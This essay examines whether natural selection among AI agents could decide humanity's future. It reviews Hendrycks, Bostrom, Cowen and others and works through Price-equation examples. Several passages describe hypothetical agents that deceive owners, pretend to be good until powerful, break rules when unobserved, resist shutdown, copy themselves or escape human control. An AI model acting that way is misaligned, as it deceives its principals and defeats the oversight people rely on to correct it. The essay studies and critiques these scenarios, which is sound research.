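# Evolutionary selection among AI agents and the long-term future of humanity

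## What does it mean to say that evolution among AI agents could decide the future?

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because its members differ in traits they pass on, and some leave more successors than others. Biologists developed the idea to explain living things, but it doesn't depend on cells or genes. Darwin applied it to languages, and later writers have applied it to customs, economies and machines. A small literature now applies it to AI agents, which are AI systems with some freedom to choose their actions as they carry out a task, such as finding and repairing faults in an operating system. People copy these systems, modify them and replace them with better ones at very unequal rates. Some writers conclude that this process, rather than any human choice, could determine what kind of civilisation exists thousands of years from now.

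### Selection without biology

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of what natural selection requires in 1970. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), some variants must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential fitness), and parents who leave many offspring must tend to have offspring who do the same (heredity). Lewontin first phrased these conditions in terms of organisms' bodies and behaviour, but he removed the reference to observable traits in 1985, as Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*. Any population that meets all three conditions undergoes natural selection, whatever its members consist of.

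In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) calls the heredity condition "retention" and considers it met if a new AI system resembles its predecessors, even if it isn't a copy of one. The resemblance might arise because its makers reused earlier designs and training data, or because it learned by imitating earlier systems.

His main example from outside biology is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator did little more than display static pages. Later ones varied in which features they added, such as tabs, video, pop-up blockers and extensions. Developers wrote each version by revising the one before it, so features that worked carried over. Users downloaded some browsers far more than others. Microsoft sheltered Internet Explorer from competition, since certain websites required it and users could not remove it, but it gained a reputation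 for being slow and insecure, it failed on a growing number of newer sites, and people stopped using it. Microsoft released the last version in 2022. Its successor, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread even to a rival company's product. In such a case, the design is what multiplies, and it can spread beyond the firm that made it.

People made every choice in that history with some idea of what they were doing, and Boudry and Friederich think this matters a good deal. They regard Lewontin's conditions as a bare minimum, which a process can satisfy while having little of the blind, gradual character of evolution in nature. The browser case therefore shows that selection can occur among artefacts, but leaves open how much of what happens to them selection explains.

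Fitness here means how much a variant spreads relative to its rivals, whether through copying, continued use or imitation, and not its health, strength or merit. Hendrycks points out that an AI system that only appears useful to its user may spread for the same reason as one that is useful. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), separates fitness from merit with the example of a plague. If it killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter than its victims, but nobody would call that a good thing.

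### Trajectory, lock-in and singleton

The long-run trajectory of civilisation is how its character and value change over thousands of years or more. Many people doubt that anyone alive now can influence it, because they expect the effects of present actions to "wash out" over a long enough period. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes this as one of the most common objections to trying to improve the far future. Selection is one way the effects could wash out. If competition kept pushing every society towards the same end state, a society's starting values would make little difference to where it finished.

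Lock-in is the opposite possibility, in which some feature of civilisation, such as its ruling values, stays fixed for a very long time, whether that feature is good or bad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks) would make extreme forms of lock-in technically feasible. They argue that such AI could preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and could run institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument doesn't establish that anyone would build such institutions or that rivals would let them stand.

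Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

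A singleton can exist without locking in its values. For example, a democratic world republic might revise its aims every generation and still remain the only power at the top. The post *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by Riedel that combines the two ideas. On this definition, the values of an artificial general intelligence are locked in if it forms a singleton and its values do not change over time.

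### Three claims in one

To say that evolution among AI agents could decide the future is to claim that selection acts on these agents, that it favours traits bad for humans, and that it settles the long-run outcome. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

Dogs show that selection can act on a population without making it dangerous. According to an article from Human Progress, breeders have selected ruthlessly against aggression towards people. A dog that attacks a person is usually put to death or at least kept from breeding. Breeders who wanted aggression towards other animals produced pit bulls and rottweilers. In both cases, dogs changed in the direction breeders wanted. AI agents could likewise change as people want if companies and customers kept the ones that did as they asked and discarded the rest. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go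 Feral* (2026) concludes more generally that the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Hendrycks doubts that human preferences would hold up under competition, but he needs an argument for that beyond Lewontin's conditions.

Selection for harmful traits also need not determine civilisation's long-term future. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, which is bad for people but has not so far determined the trajectory of civilisation. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom supposes that, in an unregulated economy of digital minds, those that gave up everything except productive work would outcompete those that kept play, art and friendship. Even then, he argues, a society could change which minds are fittest, for example by taxing the minds that only work and subsidising the others. He thinks only a singleton could do this reliably, and a reader may well doubt that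 one will form. But one can consistently believe that unrestrained selection would go badly and expect someone to restrain it. Hendrycks also allows that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection.

Another view is that selection will decide the long-run future and that the outcome will be good. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. The main argument for it is that evolution led from simple replicators to minds, language and reason, so it may continue to improve things. Bostrom replies that this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because only planets where life succeeded have observers. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, before anyone there could reflect on its origins, every observer would still look back on unbroken success. And even if the rise of intelligence were close to inevitable,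 the conditions that made conscious, playful minds useful might not last.

### From Butler to evolvable AI

The idea is nearly as old as the theory of natural selection. On 13 June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler traced the descent of machines from the lever to the machinery of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and suggested that watches, which had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, might one day drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that humans would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans.

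Butler's letter only partly matches the modern argument. He thought that selection among machines would settle who ruled the Earth, but he did not expect it to make the machines vicious. He expected them to be free of greed and jealousy, and to treat people kindly because they would need human hands to feed, repair and reproduce them. He thought people might even be better off. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of the letter. Osborne writes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler later used the piece in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

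Bostrom's 2004 paper developed this speculation into an argument that if fitness in a technologically advanced world came to depend on traits that include nothing people value, unchecked evolution would eliminate the things they value. He says he is not predicting this outcome, only arguing against confidence that it will not happen.

Hendrycks applied the argument to AI agents and to competition among companies and armed forces. He used Lewontin's conditions to argue that selection would operate, and then argued that it would favour "selfish" agents. By this he means agents that tend to spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

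The most recent version of this argument is *Evolvable AI*, which two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry replied in the same journal that they had overstated how close a dangerous form of evolution is, though he agreed that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a serious threat. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), that nobody should wait for the risk to become obvious.

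### A different argument from instrumental convergence

The evolutionary argument is easy to confuse with instrumental convergence, a better-known argument that also leads to AI systems that protect themselves and gather power. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to do both. An agent that has been switched off cannot cure diseases or win at chess, so an agent with either goal that understands its situation has a reason to stay on. More resources would also help it achieve either goal. This reasoning applies even to a single AI with no ancestors or competitors.

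The evolutionary argument needs a population, and it can do without the understanding. The rabies virus has no intelligence at all, yet it evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects, an example that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, uses to argue that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Hendrycks sets out the contrast in an appendix, where he compares his account with what he takes to be the prevailing one. Some of his entries, in paraphrase:

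| | Earlier accounts, according to Hendrycks | Hendrycks's evolutionary account |
|---|---|---|
| What advanced AI resembles | An optimiser | A form of life |
| Which AIs matter | One, inside the leading laboratory | Many, acting in the world |
| Role of intent | AIs intend to disempower humanity | AIs can behave selfishly with or without intent |
| Source of common traits | Instrumental convergence | Fitness convergence |
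| Form of the danger | A fanatical optimiser destroys humanity | Evolutionary forces wear humanity down |
| Remedy | One airtight technical solution | A range of social and technical measures |

Hendrycks uses "fitness convergence" to mean that different lineages of AI might arrive at the same traits because those traits helped them spread, just as the eye evolved separately in different branches of life because it helped each of them. This is a different mechanism from instrumental convergence, although the left-hand column is an opponent's summary of that idea and is not entirely fair. For example, instrumental convergence doesn't require that only one AI matters.

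Considering selection also leads to different predictions than considering only an agent's goals. An agent reasoning from a fixed goal would, other things being equal, hold on to power and avoid destruction, but selection sometimes favours the reverse. Hendrycks describes an agent that gives up resources to create similar agents and may sacrifice itself for them, as a worker bee dies defending relatives in the hive. This worsens the agent's own prospects but spreads the information it carries. He adds that an AI obsessed with turning the world into paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment, would fare poorly among competitors without such an obsession.

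Evidence for one argument therefore doesn't automatically support the other. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and they say this is not yet a result of evolution, although it could make evolution possible. Criticism of one argument may also leave the other unaffected. Boudry and Friederich exclude instrumental convergence from their paper, so even a complete refutation of Hendrycks would not address the argument that instrumental convergence could lead AI to seek power.

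## When does selection shape a population, and how strongly?

A population can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions and still hardly change, or even change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours if other influences are stronger. To judge how much selection matters, we therefore need to compare its effect with that of everything else that alters the population. The standard tool for this is an equation George Price published in 1970.

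### The Price equation

The Price equation describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait in one member of the population, and z̄ is the population average. If an agent either has the trait or lacks it, z is 1 or 0, and z̄ is the share of agents that have it. Fitness, w, is the number of copies or successors a member leaves, and w̄ is average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w,z), is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no tendency either way. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. Multiplying Δz by w gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

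The covariance term is the change due to selection. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the other term "transmission". It covers every change that doesn't come from some members leaving more successors than others. For AI, this includes deliberate redesign. If a developer trains each new version of an agent to refuse more requests than the last, average refusals rise even if customers use all the versions equally.

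Price also rewrote the covariance as the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. So selection is strong only if the trait substantially affects fitness and varies considerably among members.

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is always true and predicts nothing. Some critics compare it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game does need to know this. He adds that the equation does not imply that either term is larger. So although Hendrycks cites it as formal support for Lewontin's conditions, it gives no reason to expect selection to outweigh transmission.

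### A population with a looser rule

Suppose half of a population of agents work under a looser constraint than the rest. Hendrycks imagines companies replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Suppose also that people copy the looser agents 1.2 times as often because they get more done. Fitness, w, is then 1.2 for the looser agents and 1 for the rest, and the trait, z, is 1 for the looser agents and 0 for the rest. The average of w is 1.1, the average of z is 0.5, and the average of w times z is 0.6, so the covariance is 0.6 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05. Dividing this by the average fitness gives 0.045, so selection alone raises the looser agents' share from 50% to 54.5% in one round of copying.

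If developers find 10% of the carriers' copies in each round and restore the stricter rule in them, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, or −0.055 after division by 1.1. This outweighs selection, and the share falls to 49.1%. It keeps falling, more slowly each round, until it settles at 40%, where the developers' corrections remove the 4.4 percentage points that selection adds in each round.

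The result depends heavily on how many copies they correct:

| Carriers' copies corrected per round | Share after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 86.1% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 51.8% | 63.2% | 70.0% | 70% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 44.1% | 40.0% | 40% |
| 16.7% | 45.5% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 43.6% | 18.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

If people copy agents with a trait 1.2 times as often as other agents, the trait dies out when developers correct at least 16.7% of the carriers' copies. Each carrier then leaves at most one uncorrected copy (1.2 × 0.833 ≈ 1), no more than other agents leave. If people copy carriers W times as often, the threshold is 1 − 1/W, so correcting about 1% of the copies cancels a 1% advantage.

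The starting share matters too. If only 1% of the agents had carried the looser rule at first, the same 10% correction rate would have let it spread to 40%. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) finds the same kind of balance between selection and mutation. If mutation makes a normal gene harmful at rate μ, and selection acts against the harmful version with strength s, that version settles at a frequency of μ/s in organisms with one copy of each gene. Selection is stronger than mutation above that frequency and weaker below it. By the same formula, if training accidentally gave a fault to 1% of agents in each round, and people copied faulty agents 20% less often, about 5% of agents would have the fault indefinitely.

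Errors in transmission can also outweigh selection. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation. Songs became simpler in all three versions of the simulation, and the three graphs look almost identical. In the first version, singers with simple, predictable songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, learners preferred virtuosos with complicated songs, but their memory lapses outweighed that preference.

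A trend in the behaviour of AI agents is therefore weak evidence of selection. If agents refuse fewer requests each year, customers may have abandoned the ones that refused, or developers may have trained every new version to refuse less. Nettle notes that geneticists can usually ignore the transmission term, because cells copy DNA the same way whatever it encodes. But people who pass on a song or a story have their own purposes and tend to change it in consistent directions. AI developers are similar, since they almost always intend a new model to differ from the old one.

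### The length of a generation

When a trait has a constant advantage, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by the same factor in every generation. With a 1% advantage, the factor is 1.01. For carriers to go from 0.1% of the population to 99.9%, the ratio must rise almost a millionfold, from 1:999 to 999:1. This takes about 1,390 generations with a 1% advantage and about 76 with a 20% advantage. These figures assume a population large enough for the effects of chance to average out. In practice, chance often eliminates a variant while it is still rare.

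At 25 years per human generation, 1,390 generations take almost 35,000 years. The same number would take about 700 years if companies replaced their agents every six months, and 58 days if agents copied themselves hourly. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not absolute time, and that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime.

However, redesign can also speed up. If developers correct 10% of the carriers' copies in every round, the carriers' share still settles at 40%, and faster rounds only get it there sooner. Faster copying is dangerous when checking doesn't keep pace. Suppose inspectors can correct 10% of the carriers per week, and copying speeds up from once a week to once a day, with the same 1.2 advantage each time. The inspectors then correct about 1.5% per round, and the carriers' share settles at 91%.

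Reproducing faster is also an advantage in itself. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two. Type A splits after one day, and type B after two. Every individual leaves two offspring, so the two types are equally fit if fitness counts only offspring. But A doubles every day, while B grows by a factor of only 1.41 a day, so A takes over. In the same way, an agent whose users passed it on after one day could displace one whose users took two.

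### Fisher's theorem

If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness. This is the idea behind the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In modern terms, the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. In the example, the variance is 0.01. Dividing by average fitness, as the Price equation requires, gives 0.009, so selection alone raises average fitness from 1.1 to 1.109.

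The theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes and offspring inherit, as the derivation in *The Price Equation Program* makes explicit. Average fitness can fall at the same time for other reasons, such as a worsening environment. When developers correct 10% of the carriers' copies, selection still adds 0.009 to average fitness, but the overall average drops from 1.1 to 1.098.

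In Hendrycks's statement of the theorem, adaptation is proportional to variation, and he uses this to argue that a diverse AI population will adapt and spread better than a uniform one. This version is too broad, because the theorem covers only inherited differences in fitness. A thousand agents with different specialities would add nothing to the variance in fitness if people copied them all equally often. Selection also reduces that variance, and once every agent carries the looser rule, selection on that rule stops.

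### Darwinian spaces

The Price equation measures selection over a single generation. Whether selection can build anything complicated over many generations depends on other features of the population. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection* (Bourrat, 2019) explains that a "minimal" Darwinian population need only meet the three standard conditions. "Paradigm" cases can also produce new and useful structures.

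To show the range in between, Godfrey-Smith places populations in a space whose dimensions include the fidelity of inheritance, the supply of variation, the strength of competition, the smoothness of the fitness landscape and how far success depends on an individual's own qualities. He regards the list as incomplete, and Boudry and Friederich add others for AI, such as whether traits pass only from parent to offspring. Populations are hard to score exactly on these dimensions, and O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, objects that even "high" and "low" can mislead, because a single number for a complicated property may leave out what matters. Godfrey-Smith offers the space as a rough guide, and the positions given for AI below are also rough.

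**Fidelity and variation.** High-fidelity copying keeps a successful variant intact. When fidelity is very poor, copying errors in each generation undo what selection achieved in the last, which biologists call error catastrophe. DNA replication, with its repair mechanisms, makes at most about one error per ten billion base pairs, according to figures that Boudry and Friederich cite. Copying a computer file can be even more accurate, since software can compare the copy with the original and reject it if a single bit differs.

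But perfect copying creates no variation, and without variance the selection term is zero. Some computer viruses spread much more than others, but most don't mutate, so Boudry and Friederich class them as a marginal case. Variation among AI agents has to come mainly from people or AI systems changing them, for example by retraining them or giving them new instructions. Selection would then work in bursts. In the example without corrections, the looser rule goes from 50% to 99.9% of the population in 38 rounds, and then nothing more happens until someone creates another variant. So whoever creates the variants has a great deal of influence over the direction of change.

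Fidelity is much lower when developers build a new model than when they copy an old one. Selection is still possible, because Godfrey-Smith requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations. The biologist John Endler's definition, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, also requires the resemblance to be at least partly independent of a shared environment. Two companies that train models on the same public web pages may get similar models although neither inherited anything from the other. The same problem arises in the study of human culture. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* warns against inferring faithful inheritance just because traditions last, and Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that people can keep a tradition stable by altering what they learn in the same direction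 each time. Hendrycks counts reused training data as retention, which is reasonable when a company hands the data down from one model to the next, but less so when everyone in the industry uses the same data.

**Smoothness.** On a smooth fitness landscape, a small change in a trait makes a small difference to fitness, so a population can improve step by step. On a rugged one, a small change may greatly raise or lower fitness. The landscape for AI agents is probably uneven, with many changes that users never notice and a few that decide whether a product sells. O'Connor argues against measuring smoothness with a single score, because a landscape that is half flat and half rugged could have the same average as one that is moderately smooth throughout, but populations would evolve differently on them. Ruggedness is less of an obstacle in AI because, as Boudry and Friederich point out, engineers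 can redesign a system from scratch and don't need every intermediate design to succeed.

**Vertical and horizontal inheritance.** In the standard cases of natural selection, traits pass vertically, from parents to offspring, and lineages branch like a tree. AI companies also take ideas from rivals, so traits pass horizontally between lineages. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix. That seems too strong, since bacteria often exchange genes between lineages and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

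Horizontal inheritance makes selection harder to measure because the size of the selection term depends partly on what counts as an ancestor. Nettle treats everyone who influenced a singer as an ancestor, so a singer gains fitness by being imitated. By that accounting, a company that adopts a rival's training method adds to the fitness of the rival's model. If the only ancestor is the company's own previous model, the same event counts toward the transmission term instead.

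AI agents compete for customers and computing power, so one agent's gain is often another's loss, but in a growing market an agent can lose share and still increase in number. An agent may also spread for reasons that have little to do with the agent itself, such as a manufacturer installing it on a popular phone. Godfrey-Smith attributes change to selection when it comes from differences in intrinsic properties, such as an animal's body chemistry, and to chance, or "drift", when it comes from differences in extrinsic ones, such as standing where lightning strikes.

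Bourrat shows that this test is not quite enough, because intrinsic differences can themselves result from luck. If one of two equally healthy organisms happens to catch a disease, burns up its fat and has fewer offspring, its lack of fat is intrinsic but was caused by bad luck. An AI agent might likewise build up a valuable memory only because its first customer happened to give it good data, and its later success would look like merit. AI development probably lies somewhere in the middle of this dimension, since capable agents tend to do better but distribution deals and timing also matter a lot.

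### Does guided evolution count as natural selection?

In AI development, people direct both the changes to agents and the choice of which agents to keep. Some writers would not call this natural selection. Godfrey-Smith cites a 1999 paper, which Lewontin himself co-authored, as an example of a summary that requires random variation. Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement because selection can act on variation that someone has directed, although it may then explain less of the result. He also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance within biology, since preference and choice play a large part in many natural cases.

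Gardner uses "natural selection" more strictly, only for selection among biological organisms, so in his usage AI agents could undergo selection but not natural selection. Bourrat allows two senses of "evolution by natural selection". The "contextual" sense includes any case where selection contributes to the outcome alongside other processes. The "pure" sense covers only what selection would do by itself. It therefore requires perfect inheritance, because imperfect inheritance introduces mutation, a separate process.

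Boudry and Friederich grant that guided evolution meets Lewontin's conditions. They regard the label as merely verbal and object only to predictions about AI that rely on selection being blind. That seems right, but the distinction between guided selection and guided variation matters in practice because they can have very different results. Guided selection belongs to the selection term of the Price equation, and guided variation to the transmission term.

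If the developers in the example deleted 10% of the carriers' copies instead of correcting them, the carriers' fitness would fall from 1.2 to 1.08, which is still above 1. Their share would rise to 51.9% in the first round and eventually to 100%. Correcting the same fraction holds them at 40%, because each corrected copy becomes a non-carrier. Boudry and Friederich consider guided selection more consequential than guided variation, and they are right if people decide which agents get copied at all. But if developers can reach only a small fraction of the copies, correcting those copies works better than deleting them.

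### From "the conditions are met" to "selection dominates"

Hendrycks writes that Lewontin's conditions are "all that is needed for Darwinism to take hold" and that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development". The worked example shows why the second statement doesn't follow from the first. The carriers' share settles at 40% and stays there, even though all of Lewontin's conditions still hold: agents vary, copies resemble their originals, and people copy the looser agents 1.2 times as often.

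The biologist George Williams proposed a more demanding test, suggesting that a gene could be any hereditary information whose selection bias is several or many times its rate of "endogenous change", meaning change that arises within the lineage. Frank finds the test hard to apply because the ratio shifts as a trait becomes more or less common, but it is at least based on the right quantities. Applying it to AI agents would require knowing how much a trait raises the rate of copying, how often developers alter the trait, and how many rounds of copying take place between alterations. A behaviour that developers retrain at every release could fail Williams's test even if customers strongly preferred it.

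Hendrycks also expects competition among companies and armed forces to weaken safety measures, which in the example would lower the correction rate. Whether it would fall far enough for a trait to persist depends on the size of the trait's advantage. To eliminate a trait that makes people copy an agent 1% more often, developers need to correct only about one in a hundred of the carriers' copies in each round. If the trait doubled the rate of copying, they would need to correct half. His claim is therefore most plausible for traits that bring a large advantage and are hard to detect.

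## Would selection make AI agents act against human interests?

Hendrycks thinks it would, because agents that break rules, deceive people and gain power would spread faster than agents that don't. He tells this as a story about companies and governments, which comes down to four premises:

1. Competition makes companies and states delegate more and more decisions to AI agents, because agents are cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than people. Those that hold out lose to those that delegate.
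2. Agents with weaker constraints have more options, so they get better results and spread faster.
3. Delegation weakens oversight. When an agent has gone months or years without needing correction, its owners stop checking its work, set it vaguer goals, and let it control bank accounts, other AIs and hiring.
4. Later generations of agents resemble the ones that spread, whatever the original designers wanted. This effect grows once AIs develop new AIs.

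He concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish and that people will lose control over them.

The premise about delegation has some formal support. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who use no AI, use it to complement their own skills, or use it as a substitute for them. It uses replicator dynamics, a standard method in which a strategy becomes more common whenever it does better than the population's average. Both ways of using AI do better than using none, but people who use AI as a complement can't stop substitution from spreading. The model covers human habits, so it doesn't show what happens to the AIs.

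The premise about constraints is less certain. Hendrycks points out that an agent willing to break the law can behave like a law-abiding one except when a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed. This gives it an advantage only while people can't tell the two kinds of agent apart. If they can, its willingness to break the law may be a handicap, since customers and insurers have reason to prefer an agent that can't cheat them. Fines can also remove the advantage. If an illegal shortcut earns a company $1 million and regulators catch it one time in ten, any fine above $10 million makes the shortcut unprofitable on average. Weak constraints therefore help an agent mainly where detection is rare or fines are low.

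Some agents might also escape control because they are hard to remove. Hendrycks compares an AI that a company can easily turn off with one that runs much of the company's daily business. The company is more likely to keep the one it relies on, even if that agent has no desire to survive.

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness by what spreads an agent's information, not by intent. He therefore counts as selfish an AI that pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to stop, an AI so charming that its users would protest if anyone deleted it, and an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless without knowing what a human is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, repeats the example about jobs.

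This definition of selfishness covers too much. It would make the power loom selfish, because the loom's design spread and hand weavers lost their livelihoods, even though everyone who bought cheap cloth gained. Selection very likely favours AI that saves labour, but that is little evidence that it favours AI that deceives its owners or resists shutdown, and the catastrophic conclusion depends on those traits. The argument may also be circular. If fitness means spreading, and selfishness means spreading one's own information, then selection favours selfish agents almost by definition, and the only claim that could turn out false is that they spread at humanity's expense.

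Hendrycks partly answers this by arguing that mild cases add up. An AI that helps people build more capable but less understandable AIs does no obvious harm, yet it leaves people with less control. An AI that runs new infrastructure may make it so complicated that only AIs can operate it. Retraining can't remove these effects, because they come as much from how people use the systems as from the systems themselves. This is a good reason to worry about dependence on AI, but it isn't evidence that each step makes people worse off or that they couldn't reverse it.

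### Kinship, reciprocity and groups

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. Hendrycks considers the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and argues that they would lead AIs to cooperate with one another but not with humans.

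**Kin selection.** A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives, since they are likely to carry the same gene. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for identical copies it is 1.

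Suppose an agent could use some computing time to make 10 copies of itself, or give the time to another agent, which would make 15. If the other agent is an identical copy, its relatedness to the giver is 1, so its 15 copies count in full. That is more than the 10 the giver gives up, so selection favours the gift. If the two were only as closely related as siblings, the 15 copies would count as 7.5, and selection would oppose the gift. Humans carry none of the agent's information, so their relatedness to it is 0, and no benefit to them could make up for even one lost copy. Selection would even favour an agent that sacrificed itself for an identical copy, provided the copy gained more extra successors than the agent gave up.

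Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favors helping when the ratio of cost to benefit is less than relatedness. Hendrycks writes "greater than", but his conclusion about humans follows from the correct version. He also claims that AIs will have far more kinship with one another than with us, which needs qualifying. Biologists measure relatedness against the average of the competing population, so two copies of one model are close relatives in a market with many different models, but two models from rival companies may be hardly related at all. Hamilton's rule therefore predicts loyalty within a lineage, but gives no reason to expect AIs in general to side against people. Hendrycks notes that an agent may do better to compete with agents whose information differs from its own. Even within a lineage, helping achieves little if the recipient takes its extra customers from other copies of the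 same model.

**Reciprocity.** An animal may help another that is likely to return the favour. If w is the probability that they will meet again, the helper gains on average when wb > c, where b is now the value of the returned favour. With a 90% chance of meeting again, an agent that spends 10 units helping a person needs a return favour worth more than 11.1 units. Hendrycks expects people to have less and less to offer as AIs become more capable, until AIs no longer gain by helping them. Similarly, he says, we rarely cooperate with ravens because they can do so little for us.

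Reciprocity can also work through reputation, since an animal known to be helpful gets more help from others. Hendrycks thinks this would leave humans out too, because they would have little to give. But helping someone who can give nothing back can still improve the helper's reputation, if others care how it behaves. An AI that broke its promises to people might lose the trust of other AIs. Reputation gives only weak protection, though, since people who keep cows in miserable conditions seldom lose business partners over it.

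Under group selection, groups whose members cooperate may outcompete groups whose members don't. Hendrycks replies that AI-only groups would outcompete groups that include humans unless the humans contributed something. He also expects competition between groups to make AIs more hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees are kind to their own troop and vicious to others.

**Moral reasoning.** More intelligent agents might discover that they ought to treat people well. Hendrycks thinks this would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs act on them. He doubts that anyone should rely on all three conditions holding. An AI that wanted to maximise happiness might replace people with digital minds that needed less space and energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill or lie to people but do nothing for their welfare.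 Unlike reciprocity, morality could protect people who had nothing to offer. But if kindness slowed an agent's spread, selection would still favour less kind agents.

Hendrycks has more hope for well-designed incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that restrain selfish agents than for reciprocity or group selection. His case against those two depends on AIs no longer gaining anything from people. As long as AIs still benefit from people, both could favour agents that treat people well.

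### Demand, contracts and trade

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that a conclusion as drastic as Hendrycks's needed a formal model. He asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built one, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of models. Cowen proposed two assumptions for such a model.

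Cowen's first assumption was that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, just as they had already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that they would choose ruthless agents, since few people look for that when they hire an assistant. An agent's fitness would then depend mainly on human demand, and even a harsh market would not necessarily favour selfish traits, an argument also made in Quillette.

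Hendrycks's paper gives three reasons why consumer choice could favour AI agents that act against human interests. Customers see an agent's results but may not see its methods, so a company could end up with a ruthless agent by choosing the one with the best results. People also reward AIs for saying what people already believe, which favours flattery when those beliefs are wrong. And people buy things that please them now and harm them later, such as the addictive short videos that other companies copied from TikTok. These weaknesses are real, but they vary between products and are easier to correct where buyers can test the results, as with a program that either runs or crashes.

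Cowen's second assumption was that people can use contracts to control AIs, as employers do with workers whose effort they can't observe. In economic theory, if the worker doesn't mind risk, the employer can charge a fixed fee and let the worker keep whatever the job earns, which gives the worker every reason to do it well. A worker who dislikes risk would want a safer deal and would shirk somewhat, but still do a fair amount of work. If AIs shirked completely, people would stop investing in them, and selection would remove them. Such contracts work only if an AI values the payment, can afford to bear losses, and can't simply take what it wants. Hendrycks doesn't analyse them in his paper, but he argues that competition and deception would weaken people's control over which agents survive.

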